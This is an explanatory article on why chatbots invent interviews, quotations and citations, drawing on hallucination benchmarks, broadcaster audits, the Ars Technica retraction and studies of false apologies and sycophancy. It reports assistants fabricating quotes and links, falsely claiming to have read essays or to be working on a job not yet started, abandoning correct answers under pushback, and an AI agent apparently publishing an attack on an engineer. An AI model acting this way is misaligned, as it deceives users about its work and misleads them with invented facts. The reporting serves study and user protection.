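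Newer models seem better at rejecting some false premises. In Fan and colleagues' short-question experiment, models from late 2025 were more likely to decline questions about made-up items than questions about obscure real works. One question asked which gallery represents a nonexistent artwork by "Aisha K. Belmonte", who doesn't exist either, so everything in the question was unfamiliar. A question about Charley on *Rear Vision*, by contrast, contains a real author and a real programme, and only the connection between them is false. Xu and Ma tested that combination, but on models that are now about three years old.

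Someone with no prior false belief can also ask a question with a false premise, by taking the premise from the chatbot's previous answer. Hasson was politely following up Gemini's previous answer when he asked who had criticized his book, and he ended the question with "as you say".

### Earlier answers become part of the prompt

With each new question, the chatbot's software normally gives the model the conversation so far, so the model continues from its own earlier answers (self-conditioning). If one of those answers contained an invented interview, nothing in the text marks it as invented.

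Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described the effect within single answers in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether a series of flights connected two cities, and whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain university. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right on only 40 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on 17 per cent.

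Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify the answer. For example, when the team asked GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale. When they asked in a separate session whether Hale had gone there, it correctly answered that he had gone to Bowdoin. After starting with "Yes", GPT-4 had to name a senator to continue the answer, and it made a false claim that it could reject once the "Yes" was no longer in the prompt. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent.

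Those two percentages may overstate how well the models recognise false claims. Every claim that the researchers sent back for checking was false, so a model that answered no every time would have scored 100 per cent. The Hale example is more convincing than the averages because GPT-4 also gave the right college.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the same thing happens in open-ended writing, with one mistake leading to others. Zhao and colleagues tested this on biographies and found little sign of it. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and accuracy across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.2 per cent. In the unaltered biographies, a false fact made the next fact a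 little more likely to be false, but the effect had disappeared by the fact after that.

The two results are compatible if a false statement leads to more false ones only when they depend on it. Ford's films don't depend on his birth date, so a biography that gets the date wrong can still describe them accurately. But if an answer says that a prime number isn't prime, any factors it then gives will be wrong. Asking for the date of an invented interview is more like the prime number case, because any date the chatbot gives will also be false. Neither team tested this idea, but it would explain why Gemini could summarize a book accurately and still add false details to an invented interview.

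It is also uncertain whether Charley's exchange counts as snowballing in the original sense. Zhang and colleagues used the word for falsehoods that the model would reject if asked about them separately. Charley could have tested this by asking in a new chat whether he had ever appeared on *Rear Vision*, but he doesn't report doing so.

### Three turns of conversation

HalluHard, the main benchmark in Fan and colleagues' study, tests models over whole conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns.

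In every subject except programming, Fan and colleagues tell the model to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program picks out claims, searches for their sources and opens the full text when it can. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support it. To save money, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of these subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. Two people also checked about 120 of the claims. The program's verdicts matched theirs 97 per cent of the time on whether the source was real and 88 per cent on whether it supported the claim.

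By this standard, the failure rate for models without web search on research questions ranged from 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on to 97 per cent for the small GPT-5-nano. Not all of these failures are inventions, because under the judge's instructions even a true statement fails if its citation gives the wrong year.

In law, research and medicine, the share of failed claims generally rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models basing later answers on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they measured the share of wrong references in the first answers that reappeared later. On research questions, this ranged from 3.7 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which repeated 34 of its 166 wrong references. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256.

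This supports their explanation less than it seems. For every model in that count, more than three-quarters of the wrong references in the first answer never came back, so most of the later errors may have been new. A model may also repeat a wrong reference because its weights make that reference likely for the topic, and could then produce the same one in a fresh conversation. The follow-up questions also changed. In law, the instructions for writing them called for "specific and focused" questions, so later turns may have been harder simply because they asked for finer detail.

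In programming conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer errors. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations often began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. The judge also marked a programming answer as wrong if it contained a single made-up package, function or installation command, so an answer that mentions fewer of them has fewer ways to fail. A follow-up question can therefore help when it narrows the task to material already in the conversation, such as the code that needs fixing. A question about the date of an interview also narrows the subject, but it requires a fact that the conversation doesn't contain.

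HalluHard also has some evidence about length. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references at low reasoning effort and 1,073 at high. Its failure rate hardly changed, from 46.2 to 44.8 per cent, but the judge found more claims to check in the longer answers, so the number of failed claims rose from about 550 to about 650. This isn't inevitable. GPT-5.2 cited 647 references without reasoning and 920 with its highest reasoning effort, yet its failure rate fell from 46.4 to 25.7 per cent.

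### The tendency to give users what they ask for

A model might also invent a date because someone has asked for one. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that confabulation is one form of what they call over-compliance, a wider tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, inventing an interview date is over-compliance, as is accepting a false correction or helping with a dangerous request.

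Their evidence comes from inside six open models made by Mistral, Google and Meta. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. They then measured how much each neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer of the network, contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the key words of its answer:

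contribution = size of this neuron's output ÷ size of the layer's total output

A simple classifier, using as few neurons as possible, learned to distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. The "H-neurons" are those it associated with wrong answers, fewer than one in a thousand. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, it classified 84 per cent of trivia answers correctly, compared with 65 per cent for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It also classified 96 per cent of answers about invented things correctly. The method transferred less well to invented things in Llama-3.1-8B, where the classifier was right only 43 per cent of the time, worse than one using random neurons.

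Next, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these neurons by a number between 0 and 3 while the model was answering, to weaken them (below 1) or strengthen them (above 1). Strengthening them generally made the models more likely to answer questions with false premises, such as one about cats' feathers. It also made them more likely to follow a misleading passage, abandon a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions. If the slopes in the paper are in percentage points, as they seem to be, each increase of 1 in the multiplier raised this compliance by about 3 points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

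The false-premise result is the most relevant to interviews because it suggests that accepting a false premise and inventing facts involve some of the same mechanisms. But the effects were uneven. Some models became less compliant at intermediate settings, and Gemma-3-4B gave in to challenges more often at first and then less often. Following a misleading passage may also not be a fault, since the researchers had asked the models to answer from it. The researchers acknowledge that turning the neurons down isn't enough on its own to control the behaviour.

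The name "over-compliance" may also be too strong. Gao and colleagues found that the same neurons help predict errors in models that have had no post-training, and that post-training changes them relatively little. Before post-training, a model hasn't learned to serve a user, so "compliance" is an odd word for its errors. The neurons may reflect a more basic tendency, such as continuing fluently when no fact is available, which becomes compliance once the text is a conversation.

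Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the search in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two models with 4 billion weights each, Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They too found a handful of neurons that helped predict wrong answers. But 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma behaved almost like others the classifier had not selected, and no neuron appeared in the results for all three sets of questions. The method seems to find a few members of a larger group, and which ones it finds depends partly on chance.

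When Cavus and colleagues switched the selected neurons off, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so the selected ones accounted for only about one extra point. The medical model lost 0.9 points on biomedical questions. This test can't show whether the selected neurons cause errors, because it counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that stopped guessing would lose its lucky guesses and score lower. The team also didn't retest the link with compliance.

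Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for such neurons in five open models and six kinds of question, including law, finance and computer code. They measured how often a classifier ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores averaged 0.78 on the kind of question a classifier had learned from, but only 0.56 on other kinds. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between their three sets of questions, with scores from 0.63 to 0.87. It is therefore unclear whether neurons found with trivia questions would be active while a model invented an interview.

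Compliance is still a useful idea, even if nobody has located it precisely, because it might explain Westmore's photographer, which familiarity couldn't. An answer that gave her the example she wanted would have looked more helpful than an admission that ChatGPT didn't know of any.

### Better ways to ask

None of these experiments pressed a chatbot for details about one person's supposed interviews, such as who the interviewer was. HalluHard comes closest because it includes follow-up questions, but those are what a lawyer, researcher, doctor or programmer would naturally ask next. So the advice that follows extrapolates from experiments on biographies, senators and false authorship.

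Xu and Ma's results suggest asking whether something happened before asking when. A chatbot can answer "none that I know of" much more easily to "Has he given any interviews about this book?" than to "When was his interview?" Adding "if any" to a request for a list should help for the same reason.

A "whether" question can still get a false answer. In their senator questions, Zhang and colleagues asked whether such a person had ever existed. The right answer was always no, but GPT-4 got more than half wrong. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", so that the reasoning came before the verdict, the models answered all the senator questions correctly. Someone asking about an author could request the known appearances first and a conclusion afterwards. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, so this may matter less now than it did in 2023.

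A surprising claim is worth checking in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the result. The new question should be neutral. "Did Peter Charley appear on *Rear Vision*?" is better than "What did Peter Charley say on *Rear Vision*?", which repeats the false premise. If the new answer is no, the user has good reason to distrust the original claim. A second yes is much weaker evidence, because models can give a wrong answer every time, as they did on the 1,000 trivia questions that Gao and colleagues kept for each model.

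Asking for less also helps. A request for 500 words about an author's publicity tour will probably get 500 words, however little the model has to draw on. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest asking for a short answer and stopping when the useful facts run out. If the user needs one more detail, the best one to ask for is one that leads to an outside record, such as the programme's title. The user can then look through its episodes and wait to ask the chatbot what the author said on air until they have found the right one.

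Xu and Ma cite earlier research in which telling models to check for false premises made them worse at questions whose premises were true. A model with a standing instruction to do this might therefore wrongly correct an author who really had been on *Rear Vision*.

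## Why a search tool does not prevent it

Charley's book was too new for any model to have learned about its reviews in training. Searching the web is a good solution for many questions, but an assistant with a search tool can still invent an interview if it fails to run a search, find a page that answers the question, open it, report it accurately or link to it. The finished answer may look the same whichever step failed.

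### Two audits of news answers

Much of the evidence about real assistants comes from broadcasters. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search service Perplexity about the news, and BBC journalists checked 362 answers. According to Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, 51 per cent had significant problems. Of the quotations credited to BBC articles, 13 per cent differed from the original or didn't appear in the cited article.

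The BBC then joined the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, in a larger audit. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. Working in 14 languages, their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with sourcing.

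Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant problem with it. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20 per cent, and Copilot the lowest, at 4 per cent. Comparing the 12 per cent with the BBC's earlier figure of 13 per cent can't show whether quotations improved, because the BBC counted quotations and the EBU counted answers.

The questions were about current events, not authors. Each one began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, an instruction few ordinary users would type. The auditors also have a stake in the result. The EBU wants regulators to act on AI companies, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI. The overall 45 per cent depends on what these journalists considered significant, but an outsider can more easily check whether a sentence appears in an article.

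The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish press-research organization repeated the audit and presented similar results in January 2026. Google and OpenAI have since replaced the versions that the EBU tested, so its percentages describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025.

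### Answering without looking

An assistant that can search doesn't always do so. In the EBU audit, 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page. Gemini may have searched and left out the links, but some of the answers look as if the model recalled them from its training. In late May 2025, for example, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini who the Pope was. Gemini named Francis, who had died in April, and recommended looking on the NOS website.

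Copilot also named Francis as the current Pope, but its answer linked to Dutch Wikipedia and included the date of his death. It apparently had up-to-date information and still got the answer wrong.

When NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the European Union, Gemini's answer included a note that such a widely known fact didn't need a link. That rule is sensible for EU membership but would be a bad one for an author's recent broadcasts, and the familiarity signals described earlier suggest how a model might misapply it. If a well-known name makes a model less likely to decline to answer, it might also make the model less likely to search. Nobody outside the companies can easily test this, since they would need to see when each assistant runs a search.

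### When the search finds too little

The day before publication, a search for *The Truth Illusion* could have found booksellers' listings, the publisher's description, pages about Charley's documentaries and perhaps the home page of *Rear Vision*. All are relevant to the request, but none is likely to show whether he gave an interview that week.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models do with material like this. They call the text supplied with a question *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. A page saying that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient for the question of where Bob was born, though it strongly suggests one answer. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the text supplied with a question was sufficient. It was right on 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples that people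 had already labelled.

They then tested several models on three public sets of questions, with and without retrieved text. The larger models declined less often once they had something to read:

| Model | Declined, without text | Declined, with text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because the text often contained the answer and the models gave more correct answers overall with it. Gemini's drop is hard to interpret because it started out declining every question, which is unusual. More worryingly, when the text was insufficient, all the models gave many wrong answers where they should have declined. Joren and colleagues report that this happened more with retrieved text than without it, and suggest that having any related text makes a model more confident.

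A simple rule to decline whenever the text is insufficient would also block correct answers. The large models answered between 35 and 62 per cent of such questions correctly, sometimes by luck on a yes-or-no question and sometimes by combining the text with information from their training. The researchers got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and having the model decline when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers, among those the model gave, by 2 to 10 per cent. Training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer was less successful, as they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

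One of the three sets included questions built on false premises, which Joren and colleagues left out. Charley's follow-up questions were of this kind. A web page can give the date of a real interview, but hardly any page mentions that an author has not been on *Rear Vision*. However good the search is, the text it finds will therefore nearly always be insufficient to answer a question about an invented event.

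This experiment used models from 2024, and someone should repeat it on current ones. Later evidence from finished products is consistent with its result but much less controlled. The EBU report cites NewsGuard, which rates news sites and found that chatbots declined 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard connects the change to live web search, but companies changed much else about their chatbots that year, so search may be only part of the reason. In the EBU's own audit, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

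Assistants can also draw the wrong conclusion from finding nothing. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity replied that the broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge, had no information about this, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he hadn't. Assistants also wrongly told Germany's ZDF and Portugal's RTP that the broadcasters had no coverage of certain stories. So "I found no interviews" is a far better reply than an invented interview, but it doesn't prove that there were none.

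One way to limit the damage is to restrict what the assistant reads. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organizations, runs a chatbot that answers only from a curated collection of its partners' articles and links to them. After 16 months and nearly 89,700 messages, the team concluded that this works as long as the articles can answer the question. This is the project's assessment of its own product, and Joren and colleagues would attach the same condition.

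### When the page won't open

A search result usually shows a title and a line or two of text. If the software can't open the page, the model has only a headline, a name and a topic, which are enough to guess what the page says.

Some pages are behind paywalls, and some publishers block AI companies' software. Fan and colleagues found that the models they tested couldn't directly open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs.

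The effects of blocking are harder to measure from outside. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* describes a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which ChatGPT and Gemini didn't cite the BBC in any answer to a news question. Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5 per cent of answers and Perplexity in 36 per cent. City AM suggests that some tools don't cite the BBC because it objects to AI companies' use of its work. If so, assistants could give quite different answers about an author whose only real interview was on the BBC.

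Users may not know that this has happened. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports on a Reuters Institute survey of nearly 19,000 people in nine countries. Among those who used AI for news, 17 per cent said they had used it in the past week to read articles behind a paywall. The researchers say they can't tell whether it worked. A reader without a subscription can't easily tell either, since a summary written from the headline might look much like one written from the article.

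### The Ars Technica retraction

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent had then apparently published an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article quoted from him.

Two days later Ars Technica replaced the article with a statement by its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher. In *Editor's Note* (2026), Fisher acknowledged that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. The site bans AI-generated material unless it is clearly labeled and included as a demonstration. Fisher wrote that a review of recent work had found no other problems and that the incident appeared to be isolated.

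The statement establishes that the quotations were false and that an AI tool produced them. The main source for how they got into the article is the reporter's own account, which is available here secondhand. Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, said he was working while ill and had tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help him "extract relevant verbatim source material", according to an extract from Futurism's report in Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. A summary in Particle.news' *Ars Technica Retracts Story After AI-Fabricated Quotes Were Attributed to a Source* says he also used a tool based on ChatGPT and accepted responsibility for not verifying the text. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that Ars Technica later dismissed him.

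It is unclear whether either tool retrieved the text of Shambaugh's blog. If neither did, the model had to write his quotations from other information, such as his name and the story of the rejected code. That would be enough to produce plausible quotations, because what an engineer in that position would say is fairly predictable. If a tool did retrieve the blog, the model must have changed or added to his words afterwards. A record of each tool's page requests and the responses would distinguish the two explanations.

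Steven Rosenbaum had hundreds of citations to check in his book about truth, while Edwards was writing about one man, Shambaugh, who had published his own account online. According to Particle.news, Shambaugh said the quotations appeared neither on his blog nor anywhere else, so comparing the draft with the blog would have exposed them.

### Words the page doesn't contain

A model can put a paraphrase in quotation marks even when the right article is in its prompt, because the way it generates text does not force it to copy the article's wording.

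The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer quoted Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the union Unite, as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said they couldn't "afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's version kept the sense and the figure of £8,000 but made her wording more formal. The same answer included a quotation from the union and another from the city council that the BBC couldn't find in the cited articles, and it couldn't find the council's anywhere else either.

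Small changes can alter the meaning more seriously. In an answer about Türkiye, Perplexity quoted a sentence ending with the claim that the criteria for EU membership "remain unmet". In the source, the European Parliament said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The change turned a statement of policy into a finding about Türkiye.

In an answer about a minerals deal, ChatGPT correctly quoted a description of the deal as "balanced and fair" but attributed it to Volodymyr Zelensky. The article it cited had correctly named the speaker as Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister.

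### Links that don't support the claim

The assistants in the EBU audit differed most in sourcing. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers, compared with 24 per cent of ChatGPT's and 15 per cent each of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

Gemini often named a broadcaster in the text without linking to it. When CBC News asked about the causes of the Los Angeles fires, for example, Gemini listed factors "according to CBC News", but none of its five links went to CBC. The journalists found false or uncheckable attributions like this in 54 per cent of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4 per cent of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that its own request for the broadcaster's material prompted them. If that is right, Gemini named the requested source without providing it, much as ChatGPT gave Westmore the kind of woman she had asked for.

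Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced links that looked real but led to pages that had never existed, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on controversial subjects.

Other links were real but useless. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three of them. The others included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations".

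HalluHard, the benchmark of three-turn conversations from the previous section, shows how much a search tool helps. Fan and colleagues tested two leading models of late 2025 with search off and on. The figures are the shares of claims that failed the check, except for programming, where they are the shares of whole answers that failed.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, off | Claude Opus 4.5, on | GPT-5.2-thinking, off | GPT-5.2-thinking, on |
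|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. In two of the eight comparisons, the failure rate was 2 or 3 points higher with search, which could be chance. Even with search, the better model failed on about three claims in ten.

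On research questions, Fan and colleagues also found that search reduced GPT-5.2's rate of claims with a missing or wrongly described source from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent. The rate of claims that the source didn't support fell less, from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent.

In percentage points those two falls are almost the same size, which is a clue to what search changed. A source that doesn't exist can't support anything, so nearly every claim in the first group was in the second group too. Subtracting the missing sources from all failures leaves the claims that had a real source but went beyond it:

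search off: 75.3 − 28.1 = 47.2 per cent

search on: 52.6 − 6.4 = 46.2 per cent

Search largely removed GPT-5.2's bad references, but the share of all its claims that cited a genuine source that didn't support them hardly changed, and was still almost half. Search did help a little here, because many more claims had a genuine source when it was on, and the failure rate among those claims fell from about 66 to 49 per cent.

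Claude improved much more. The same subtraction gives 45.4 per cent with search off and 22.6 per cent with it on. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, and they think this probably explains the difference. Some of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims may therefore come from papers it found but couldn't open.

The paper gives an example of a claim that goes beyond its source. A model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as evidence that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper says that the answers should not change over time. A reader who clicked the link would have found the right paper and title, but would have had to read the paper to notice the mistake.

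A working link is weaker evidence than it used to be that an interview took place. A model without a search tool may invent an interview and cite a dead link, which reveals the invention. An assistant with search could cite the real home page of *The Listening Post* for the same invented interview.

### Where search works well

Chatbots with search do very well on short questions with one undisputed answer. Fan and colleagues cite SimpleQA scores of 90 per cent for a search version of GPT-4o and 95.1 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. About 3 per cent of SimpleQA's answers may be wrong, so there is little room to improve. In the test by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5 was right 49 per cent of the time on the same questions. The gap is very large, but it is only a rough measure of what search adds because the set-ups differ.

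The EBU audit shows a similar pattern. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants struggled with fast-moving stories and with questions that required them to separate fact from opinion.

The assistants were also getting better. In the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. This may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be chance with samples of this size.

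A chatbot with a search tool should therefore get the date of an established novelist's prize right, and probably the title of a radio interview that has its own web page. It may be unreliable about what she said in that interview if there is no transcript, and about the reception of a book that nobody has reviewed yet.

### Checking the quotation

Most people don't check the links. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them. In the survey covered by ECO, 72 per cent of people who use AI for news said they trusted the answers.

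The most useful check on a quotation is to search the cited page for three or four consecutive words from it, which takes less than a minute with the browser's find command. If they aren't there, the reader can search for a name or number from the quotation. In the Birmingham example, searching the BBC article for "drastic pay reductions" would have found nothing, but searching for "8,000" would have led to Graham's real words.

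If the words are there, it helps to read the sentences around them to see who is speaking. A text search would have found the phrase about the minerals deal, but only the surrounding text would have shown that it was Svyrydenko's. Checking the date also helps, since Copilot once cited a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way.

A link does not verify a quotation if the page won't open, even on a reputable site, or if it leads only to a programme's home page. Nobody should print the words in quotation marks until someone has read or heard them in the episode itself.

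Publishers could automate much of this without using AI. A short program could compare every quotation in a draft with a saved copy of the cited source and flag any that don't match word for word. It would wrongly flag translations and legitimate cuts, which an editor could clear by hand, and it would miss real words credited to the wrong speaker. But if Shambaugh's account is right, it would have flagged every invented quotation in the Ars Technica article before publication.

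## What the chatbot's apology and explanation show

Opening a cited page takes some effort, so many people check a doubtful answer by challenging the chatbot that gave it. When Charley told Gemini that he had made none of the appearances it listed, it apologized and gave hallucination as the cause. Such a reply claims that the earlier answer was false, that a certain cause produced it, and often that the next answer will be better. Charley already knew that the earlier answer was false. For a reader who doesn't know whether an interview took place, the apology is evidence only if chatbots apologize more readily for false answers than for true ones.

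### Essays that ChatGPT hadn't read

In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published unedited screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT. She had asked it to help her choose which of her essays to link in a query letter to an agent.

ChatGPT's answers quoted lines the writer had never written and described broken links as if it had opened them. As she grew suspicious, ChatGPT produced apologies, more false assurances and eventually a description of its own conduct as "careless and dishonest". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLMs* (June 2025), thinks it probably wasn't reading the links at all. He also rejects the self-description, because the program was only predicting text that suited the context.

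If he is right, the chatbot's confession was correct that its earlier comments had no basis, but it was unreliable about everything else. A person who discussed essays without reading them would be careless or dishonest, and by then the conversation read like one with such a person. The program was therefore likely to produce a self-accusing apology next, whatever had happened inside it.

A newsletter writer who had almost certainly read Guinzburg's post tried the same thing with his own essay, "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank". His account, *When The Oracle Lies*, quotes the replies at length. He gave ChatGPT a link that led to an intermediate page instead of the essay. ChatGPT claimed to have retrieved the essay, then analyzed it as a piece about a 1984 television film of the same name, which he hadn't mentioned.

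He asked ChatGPT whether it had read the essay or made assumptions from the title and their past conversations. It replied that its answer was "based solely on the title", apologized, and added, "I've now read your real piece". Its new summary described his grief for a dead brother, but he has never had a brother. He got a reasonable summary only after pasting in the whole text.

The explanation was probably right, since the film and the essay share a title. But he had suggested two possible causes himself, and ChatGPT agreed with one of them. In the same message, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it had now read the essay. Anyone who took the explanation as a sign that the problem was fixed would have had more reason to believe what ChatGPT said about the brother.

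Blackbird Writers' *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind?* describes a more useful confession. ChatGPT told a writer that a long editing job would take several hours, and over the next three days it kept asking for another hour or two. When she asked whether it was being honest, it admitted that it hadn't started, apologized and expressed shame. It then finished the job in less than five minutes. The admission was almost certainly true, because a chatbot in an ordinary conversation doesn't keep working between messages. The expression of shame isn't further evidence that it was true.

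### Apologies for things that never happened

In the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a blogger opened new chats and complained about advice that ChatGPT had never given. It apologized for recommending a giraffe as chief executive of a start-up and for advising her to trade a cow for three beans. It also explained its reasoning, saying, for instance, that the giraffe had impressed it with "superficial traits".

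Those prompts are obvious jokes, so joking back is reasonable. Her complaint about radishes is better evidence because it was believable. ChatGPT had given her no earlier advice, but it apologized for telling her to plant them too late, said it had given timing suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. As she points out, the promise couldn't affect any other conversation.

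A model in a new chat has no record to check, so accepting the user's account may be mere politeness. Inventing a reason for the mistake is harder to defend. In Charley's case, though, the false interviews were still in the prompt when Gemini apologized, so the apology at least referred to a real mistake.

*Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, asked ordinary models about bad habits that developers had deliberately trained into other models, and counted false confessions. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions, while two versions of Qwen did so once each. Some of Llama's confessions may be true in a general sense, since models invent citations without special training. But Llama confessed about as often to three other habits, including self-promotion, which suggests it confesses too readily.

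### Giving way when the answer was right

For a reader who doesn't know the truth, an apology changes the odds that the earlier answer was false as follows:

odds after the apology = odds before × P(apology | answer was false) ÷ P(apology | answer was true)

Suppose that a chatbot, when challenged, apologizes for 80 per cent of its false answers and 40 per cent of its true ones. For a user who thought an interview equally likely to be real or invented, an apology would raise the chance that it is invented from 50 to 67 per cent. If the chatbot apologized for 80 per cent of both, the user would learn nothing from the apology. These percentages are illustrative, but researchers have measured how often models abandon correct answers.

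*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested one Qwen model and one Llama model. When their first answer was correct, a challenge led them to a wrong one 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the same challenge led them to the correct one only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of the time. These aren't exactly the two probabilities in the formula, because a model that swaps one wrong answer for another has also given way, but they show that believing the corrected version is risky. At those rates, challenging every answer would make a model less accurate unless more than about three-quarters of its first answers were wrong.

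Asking "Are you sure?" was more effective at making Qwen back down than claiming authority or making an emotional appeal, while the emotional appeal worked best on Llama.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, in eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In about 760,000 trials, they replayed a question and an answer, followed by one line of pushback and a request to answer again. They repeated each trial without the pushback to subtract the changed answers that would have occurred anyway.

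Part of the study used 240 short moral dilemmas. When a user fairly confidently stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback. When the user mildly disputed the answer without stating an opinion, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, so a model that keeps its answer under one kind of challenge may change it under the other. The effect of a stated opinion was also about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model had given split answers when asked repeatedly. If facts about people work the same way, a model will change its answers most easily about little-known authors, on whom it is least reliable.

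Huang and Zhang scored answers to a set of arithmetic problems as right or wrong, which they hadn't done with verdicts on the moral dilemmas. Each problem involved working out whether a number in a simple program would end up above a certain value after many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points after a confident opinion and 65 after a mild dispute. It often did so by working through the problem again. Without pushback, 15 per cent of its replies showed written calculations. Under four of the six polite kinds of pushback, between 70 and 91 per cent did, and most of those replies reached the correct answer.

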